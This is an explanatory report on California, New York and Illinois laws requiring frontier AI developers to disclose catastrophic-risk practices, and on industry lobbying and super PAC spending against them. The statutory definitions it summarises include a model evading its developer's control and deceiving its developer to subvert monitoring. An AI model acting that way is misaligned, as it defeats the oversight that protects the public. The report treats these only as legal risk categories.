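# Industry resistance to state AI transparency laws, and the case for a federal standard

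## What state AI transparency laws require

State AI transparency laws require the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a state agency. Three states have such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

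The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the text of New York's bill with California's, almost verbatim, and that legislators then negotiated a few additions. Illinois used the same template but is the only one of the three to require an annual audit by an outside body.

Developers began publishing safety documents voluntarily before any of these laws existed, and the major ones were doing so by 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges this in its opening findings, but justifies legislation on the grounds that some developers' reporting was too thin or too inconsistent to protect the public. SB 53 made publication a legal duty, with a fine for violations.

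### Disclosure, conduct and liability

Much of the argument over these laws is about whether they impose disclosure, conduct or liability rules. A disclosure rule makes a company publish or report something, as SB 53 does when it requires a written account of how a developer handles catastrophic risk. A conduct rule requires or forbids a particular action. New York's original RAISE bill, for example, barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarizes critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages. A liability rule makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Ordinary negligence law, for example, lets people sue a company for damages if its carelessness injured them.

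The three state laws are mostly disclosure rules, though they also regulate some conduct. A large developer must follow its own published safety plan, and in California and Illinois a developer may not punish certain employees for raising concerns. None of the laws sets a level of risk above which a company must withhold a model, and none gives victims a new right to compensation. All three leave existing legal remedies unchanged. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds only that a large developer may still argue that someone else caused the harm.

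### Who must comply

Every duty in the three statutes depends on the definition of a frontier model, which is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The count includes both the original training run and later training that refines the model. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties.

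The state laws set a high threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union AI Act's 10^25, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In July 2026 the firm said a handful of models exceeded the state threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On the firm's reading, any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states falls under that state's law, wherever the developer is based.

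Computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability. If a developer uses fewer than 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as those the law covers, that model needs no transparency report, however dangerous it may be. Anticipating this problem, the California Legislature required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take another bill. The Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day need a separate law.

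A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But all three statutes impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers, so a well-funded startup with little revenue faces no fine for breaching those duties. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

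### What counts as catastrophic

All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the damage figure at more than $1 billion, though press accounts have differed on it.

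Scale alone is not enough. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

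The statutes exclude information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in a company's share value. They also do not cover a chatbot that harms one user or a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands, although other laws may.

### What developers publish

The central document is the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework" and which only large frontier developers must write. It has to cover ten subjects. Mainly, it must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies when one does, and how it reviews those protections before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which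 a thief could copy), responds to incidents, and manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining subjects are recognized standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

The statutes let each developer decide what its framework says, including its danger thresholds. A lax threshold is legal as long as the developer describes it honestly. But the developer must "implement" and "comply with" what it has written, so it can be fined for breaking its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year. It can also rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since it requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires a description of how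 the developer "approaches" it.

The second public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A company may include all this in the model card or system card that it publishes anyway. Only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

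Developers must publish the report when they release a model, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff requires no public document, even if it is the company's most capable. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

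All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A statement does not violate the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### What developers report to the state

Large developers must send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months by default. The summaries partly make up for the lack of disclosure about unreleased models, although the public never sees them. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying California in writing, but New York's regulator has to agree to it.

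The other confidential reports cover critical safety incidents, a narrower category than the name suggests. Four kinds of event qualify. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

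If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft. That limit was a late change to SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", and New York and Illinois copied the narrower version.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The 72-hour clock can start before the company is certain, once it has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Crowell & Moring describe the 24-hour window as the most stringent timeline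 and attribute it to Illinois, but California's SB 53 included it earlier.

Members of the public may also file incident reports. California accepts them through an online portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*. All three states exempt developers' incident reports from public records requests. The public instead gets an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. These summaries begin in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

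### Whistleblowers and audits

California and Illinois protect employees who report a violation of the state's Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's amended law has no such section. Both states limit the protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department has to rely on general whistleblower law. Crowell & Moring write that the Illinois Act also protects contractors, but its text refers only to employees.

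Large developers in California and Illinois must run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. California's SB 53 requires this channel in almost the same words as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as an Illinois improvement on California. California gives employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge may also order the company to pay a winning employee's legal fees.

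Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially met the Act's framework and transparency requirements, where it departed from them and why, and whether its internal controls work. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

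The Illinois General Assembly set rules to keep the auditor independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

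New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each model. It does not require audits, despite some accounts to the contrary, so a developer that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that but would not have to hire any.

### Enforcement, and the three laws side by side

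In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to hire an auditor. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed $10 million, which is probably why that figure is still cited. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies subject to these fines, those with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Fines for several violations could add up, but the laws seem to rely on publicity and the attorney general's attention at least as much as on the money.

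New York and Illinois also require something close to registration. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for a missing or false filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement falls well short of a license, because neither statute lists grounds for rejecting a complete filing.

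| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
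| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Rulemaking power | Narrow: may recognize federal incident-reporting rules | Broad: may add reporting and publication duties | No general power in the Act |

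Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives California's start date; the others are in the statutes. Illinois has two start dates, which has caused confusion. The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, including its requirements for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the transparency report, but the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later. The delay probably changes little for the framework, since any large developer that operates in California has needed one there since the start of 2026.

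Rulemaking may be the most important difference between the state laws. In California and Illinois, new disclosure duties would generally require a new bill. Under New York's RAISE Act, the regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements whenever it decides that they would serve safety and transparency. The New York State Senate included examples, such as information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The act could therefore require more disclosure in 2028 than when it takes effect in 2027, without another vote by the legislature.

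### Preemption and the parties to the dispute

These state requirements stand only as long as federal law allows them, because Congress can preempt, or displace, state law. A federal standard could be a floor, which lets states add stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, if Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, Illinois could keep requiring audits only if the federal law were a floor.

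The state laws would let developers meet some requirements by following a recognized federal rule. California and New York may recognize a federal incident-reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, a recognized federal rule can replace the whole Act, but it must require third-party audits of comparable strength. California also blocks local laws adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

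Several groups fight over these rules. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train the models. Investors, especially venture capital firms, own stakes in developers and in the many smaller companies that build on their models. Trade associations lobby for their members, which lets a company oppose a bill without doing so under its own name. Advocacy groups campaign for bills and sometimes help write them. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Governors sign or veto bills, and can threaten a veto to bargain over the text. Congress could replace all three laws with a single statute, but had passed no equivalent when Pritzker signed SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported that he blamed this on "special interests that profit from the industry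 having no regulation".

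## How companies opposed and reshaped the California and New York bills

The California and New York laws are both weaker than the bills that came before them. AI companies, investors and trade groups fought those bills from 2024 until the end of 2025, and they did not all want the same thing. Their resistance took five forms:

- Seeking a veto means asking the governor to reject the whole bill. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms, ran a page called *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that urged readers to tell Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.
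- Removing provisions leaves a bill alive without its most demanding parts. SB 53 lost its audit requirement shortly before the California Legislature passed it.
- Substituting a milder text replaces the whole bill at once, as Hochul proposed to do with the RAISE Act in December 2025.
- Delaying postpones a decision or a start date. The RAISE Act would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, in March 2026. The start date is now January 1, 2027.
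- Supporting a bill on conditions means offering approval in return for changes. A representative of Tech:NYC, the New York technology industry's lobbying group, told The New York Times that it wanted a RAISE Act closer to California's law.

Veto campaigns are easy to document because campaigners usually ask for a veto in public. The other forms of influence are harder to attribute, since a bill can lose a clause or gain a later start date for reasons unrelated to companies. New York's later date, for example, also gives the state time to set up the office that will run the law.

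### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The fight began with SB 1047, which California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote before SB 53. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. It would also have covered derivative projects in which another company had invested $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

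The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have regulated conduct far more than SB 53 does. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before it started training and keep the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and protected whistleblowers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model.

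Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted the bill, which would have imposed a form of liability on developers (Matt Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The legislature passed it anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether people would use it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

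Newsom's veto message was less favorable to industry than the veto itself. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but applies its main duties only to companies above a certain revenue. If a law limited to the biggest models gives a false sense of security, SB 53 does too. Its scope is, if anything, narrower than SB 1047's, but it demands much less of the companies it covers, so it seems unlikely that scope alone decided the veto.

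### From the veto to SB 53

The day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to a California State Senate press release, Newsom asked the group for "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks.

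In a passage in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the experts call "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential to aligning commercial incentives with public welfare.

Wiener drew on their report for SB 53 and dropped the most disputed parts of his earlier bill, including the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the Board of Frontier Models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that he ended one social media message announcing the bill's transparency provisions with "No liability". His office presented the bill as turning developers' own voluntary commitments into law, which companies could accept much more easily than a requirement to hold back a product.

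SB 53 then lost more provisions in the legislature. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual third-party audits, following the working group's advice. It delayed their start until 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry could grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis. On September 2 the bill still required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). After further amendments on September 5, it contained neither this requirement nor the audits. San Francisco Public Press lists lower fines, narrower whistleblower protection and looser incident reporting among the other late changes.

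Legislators had little time to examine the amended SB 53. The bill had changed so much since July that the Assembly's privacy committee had to hear it again on September 11. The chair allowed two witnesses on each side, two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

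### The RAISE Act before Hochul's rewrite

New York's bill also shrank before it reached the governor. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave the top AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said some offered "very substantive engagement". Others, particularly California venture capital groups, gave no feedback and then became some of the most vocal groups spending money to kill the bill, he said.

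In a memo introducing the bill, Bores said that AI labs should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The version the legislature voted on did not include the provisions on outside review and employees. An earlier New York State Senate version required an annual independent audit and barred retaliation against employees, whom it defined to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Bores explained that New York labor law already provided most, if not all, of the protections in the whistleblower section.

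The sponsors also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that someone else does with its model. In the earlier version, such harm counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Under the later version, it counted only if those activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

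This narrower bill, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025, was still much more demanding than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the tests. It also barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text did not make this ban depend on the developer's own tests or judgment, although Transformer and MultiState both described it that way. The attorney general could have sued over a model that its developer considered safe, and a judge would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

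The June bill would also have required developers to report certain incidents even if no one had been hurt. The reportable incidents were the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, so long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

### What Hochul proposed and what the sponsors won back

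A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can bargain over it after the legislature has passed it. The governor agrees to sign, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. No law forces the legislature to keep the deal, but no legislature has tried to break one, according to MultiState. By custom, lawmakers hold a bill back until the governor asks for it. Hochul could therefore leave the RAISE Act undecided for six months, and opponents could keep lobbying throughout.

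In December 2025 the New York governor's office sent the RAISE Act's sponsors a marked-up copy with the entire text crossed out and replaced by SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. Issie Lapowsky first reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had reviewed the document. One source described the governor's position as "Take it or leave it."

The sponsors still managed to negotiate. After Hochul signed the legislature's bill, Gounardes introduced the agreed replacement on January 8, 2026. The Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki. Hochul signed the replacement eight days after the original bill was due to take effect.

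The table below compares the legislature's bill, Hochul's proposal as journalists described it, and the final law. Developers make a distilled model by training a smaller model on a larger one or its output, to get similar capabilities.

| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model | Yes, if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
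| Third-party audit | None; dropped before passage | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Actual harm, or certain events showing increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
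| Distilled models | Covered if computing costs exceed $5 million | No separate coverage | No separate coverage |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risk |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, including its reasonable-belief trigger, and higher fines for repeat violations. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes also pointed to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has broader authority than California's agency.

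They did not recover the provisions that would have constrained developers most, including the release ban and the early-warning definition of an incident. The revenue test leaves out companies such as Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's startup, according to Transformer. Dropping the distillation clause helps any company that copies a frontier model's abilities cheaply, unless its own model also passes 10^26 operations. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way.

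In some respects, though, the final law is stricter than the bill the legislature passed in June. Its casualty threshold for a catastrophe is about half as high, and it adds loss of control over a model to the ways a catastrophe can happen. It also drops the demanding test for harm through another person, as Justine Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul's office also brought in California's text, which added two new duties, the transparency report and the summaries of risk from internal use.

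### Lobbying and advertising

The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign. City & State (2025) reported that in June 2025 the group sent New York legislators a memo arguing that the RAISE Act and other AI bills "go far beyond targeted oversight". Transformer found in state disclosure records that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, covered "grassroots mobilization" through social media, online petitions and community outreach.

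The network spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills between June and early October. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than 6 million times. It also spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, which appeared about 2 million times. Some of the Facebook ads came with a form letter for readers to send to the governor.

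The group also sent text messages to New Yorkers in the weeks before Hochul's decision. Gounardes joked to San Francisco Public Press that the messages and ads claimed the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, also asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale".

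Large companies also lobbied, but their spending on any one bill is harder to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. In California, state records reviewed by San Francisco Public Press show that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, which it eventually endorsed. A bill's supporters therefore also pay to shape it, though the sum doesn't show which changes Anthropic asked for or whether its endorsement depended on them.

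When the RAISE Act was signed, its sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said opponents had spent "millions" to kill it or water it down (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The American Innovators Network's contracts and advertisements come to roughly $350,000. The sponsors' figure may well be right if it includes the big companies' lobbying or election spending, but they did not itemize it.

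Universities were among the opponents through their membership in the AI Alliance, an association for open-source AI, meaning models released for others to use and modify. The alliance says it has more than 190 member organizations. In a June 10 letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) called the RAISE Act's obligations "unworkable" and predicted that the bill would effectively ban large open-source models in New York. The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* lists New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame among the alliance's members, along with the engineering schools of Penn and Yale. From November 23, the alliance ran ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", citing the state's 400,000 high-tech jobs.

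A university's membership in the alliance does not mean that it approved the letter or the ads. The bill posed little direct risk to universities because it exempted academic research at accredited colleges. The alliance responded that company laboratories might stop working with New York academics to avoid the law.

The RAISE Act also had many supporters. San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favor of the bill out of the 79 legislators received, and a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. Labor groups, startups, investors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, spoke up for it.

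### Whether lobbying diluted the bills

Gounardes, who sponsored the New York bill, believes that industry pressure influenced its final form. He told San Francisco Public Press that during the December negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community", and he named Andreessen Horowitz. He also confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. Because he took part in the talks, he is a good source on what her office demanded, but a weaker one on why. He could not see how the governor's staff weighed the pressure, and because he accepted a weaker bill, he has an obvious reason to blame lobbyists.

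In the week of Hochul's proposal, the super PAC Leading the Future released its first attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. This is possible, since the group had been threatening Bores since November. But the ad's timing proves little, because an ad released in the same week as a finished counterproposal cannot have done much to shape it.

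Both supporters and opponents of the bill raised money for Hochul, so donations alone cannot explain why she chose the milder text. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, according to David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect. Bores co-hosted one in October that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected her of letting the bill linger to collect from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

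The governors may simply have preferred lighter rules. Hochul has negotiated changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor, so rewriting a bill is normal for her, although striking its entire text is not. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor with that in mind might protect the industry without being lobbied. But lobbying works partly by shaping what officials prefer, and nobody outside the two offices can separate its influence from the governors' own views.

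Hochul's office rewrote New York's bill by copying California's whole text, including duties that the legislature's bill had lacked. A wish for uniform rules explains this better than a wish only to please companies, because a governor who just wanted to lighten their burden could have deleted the release ban and cut the fines. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups had also been urging a text closer to SB 53, so a governor who wanted matching laws for her own reasons would still have done what they asked.

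Lapowsky's sources gave the best evidence that lobbyists did not simply dictate the bill. They said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had pushed for, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This is consistent with the group's public request for a law closer to SB 53, which did not have to mean an identical one. However, the sources were anonymous and critical of the proposal, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. Tech:NYC was also one of the milder opponents. The American Innovators Network had wanted a veto, and in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* it thanked Hochul for her amendments while complaining about a "growing patchwork" of state laws.

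The case that industry influenced the bill is stronger in California. San Francisco Public Press, citing Rolling Stone, reports that technology lobbyists objected to early versions of SB 53 and converged on the Capitol in the last weeks before it passed. The bill lost its audit requirement in those weeks, even though Newsom's own experts had recommended outside checks and an Assembly committee had already given companies until 2030 to prepare. It is unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for records of contacts with industry, and legislative officials refused to release them. Still, lobbying probably contributed to the changes, because their timing is hard to explain otherwise.

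If so, the lobbying in Sacramento also weakened New York's law, whatever Hochul's motives were. For example, California requires companies to report stolen model weights only after someone is hurt. Gounardes's office saw that condition as a loophole, so it wrote the RAISE Act to require a report of any theft that showed increased risk. Hochul's text brought the condition back by copying California's law, so no company needed to ask for it in Albany.

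The opponents failed to get a veto in New York, and the final law still kept the shorter reporting deadline and gave the regulator broad rulemaking power. Leading the Future has since cited its support for the RAISE Act as evidence that it does not oppose state laws, CNBC reported, although it spent about $8 million against Bores. Gounardes is trying to strengthen the law again with a bill he introduced in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028.

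## Trade associations and election spending

A company can oppose a bill without doing so in its own name. It can pay dues to a trade association that fights the bill, join a coalition with a more appealing name, or give to a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. Its executives and investors can also spend their own money on elections through committees, whose names appear on the ads instead of the company's.

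A trade association's members pay its staff to write letters, testify and meet legislators under the association's name. The Chamber of Progress, which asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, includes Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon as members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The association could make that request without any of the four companies taking a public position.

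TechNet, a network of technology executives, lobbies in Washington and in state capitals. NetChoice does too, and is best known for suing states over their internet laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has promoted open markets and open networks for more than 50 years, and it tracks AI bills around the country in *State Legislation*. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, an open-source association, in 2023. Large companies often join several such groups. Google and Amazon have both belonged to CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, so letters from all three opposing a bill may represent many of the same companies.

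Membership does not prove that a company agrees with its association, though, just as it does not prove that universities agree with the AI Alliance. A company may join for help with taxes or trade and care little about the association's view of an AI bill. A developer can also negotiate politely with a bill's sponsor while its association asks for a veto. An outsider usually can't tell whether the two disagree or are coordinating.

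### How super PACs work

Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC. They can take unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on advertising, mail and phone calls for or against a candidate, as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they help.

Super PACs must disclose their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A group normally has 48 hours to report any expense of at least $10,000. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. Each entry lists the payee, the purpose, the candidate and whether the money supports or opposes that candidate. In an August 2026 filing, Think Big, one of the AI super PACs, reported a payment of $215,803.23 to a consulting company in Sparks, Nevada.

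Committees name their donors later, in periodic reports, so a committee that starts late can spend money before its donors are public. Building the Future, which supports data centers, began advertising in mid-October 2026. It spent $2.51 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which still listed no donors for the group on December 1. The first reports after the election were due on December 3, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

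Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can spend money on politics without ever naming their donors. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the nonprofit's name. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted at least $1.9 billion in spending on the 2024 federal elections by nonprofits and shell companies with undisclosed donors.

The recipients of super PAC spending can also be hard to trace. The Intercept found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules by hiding from the public which firms did the work. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

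### Leading the Future and Meta

Fortune (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a political network with $100 million for politicians friendly to AI. The network wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker of election filings, the network copied the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it.

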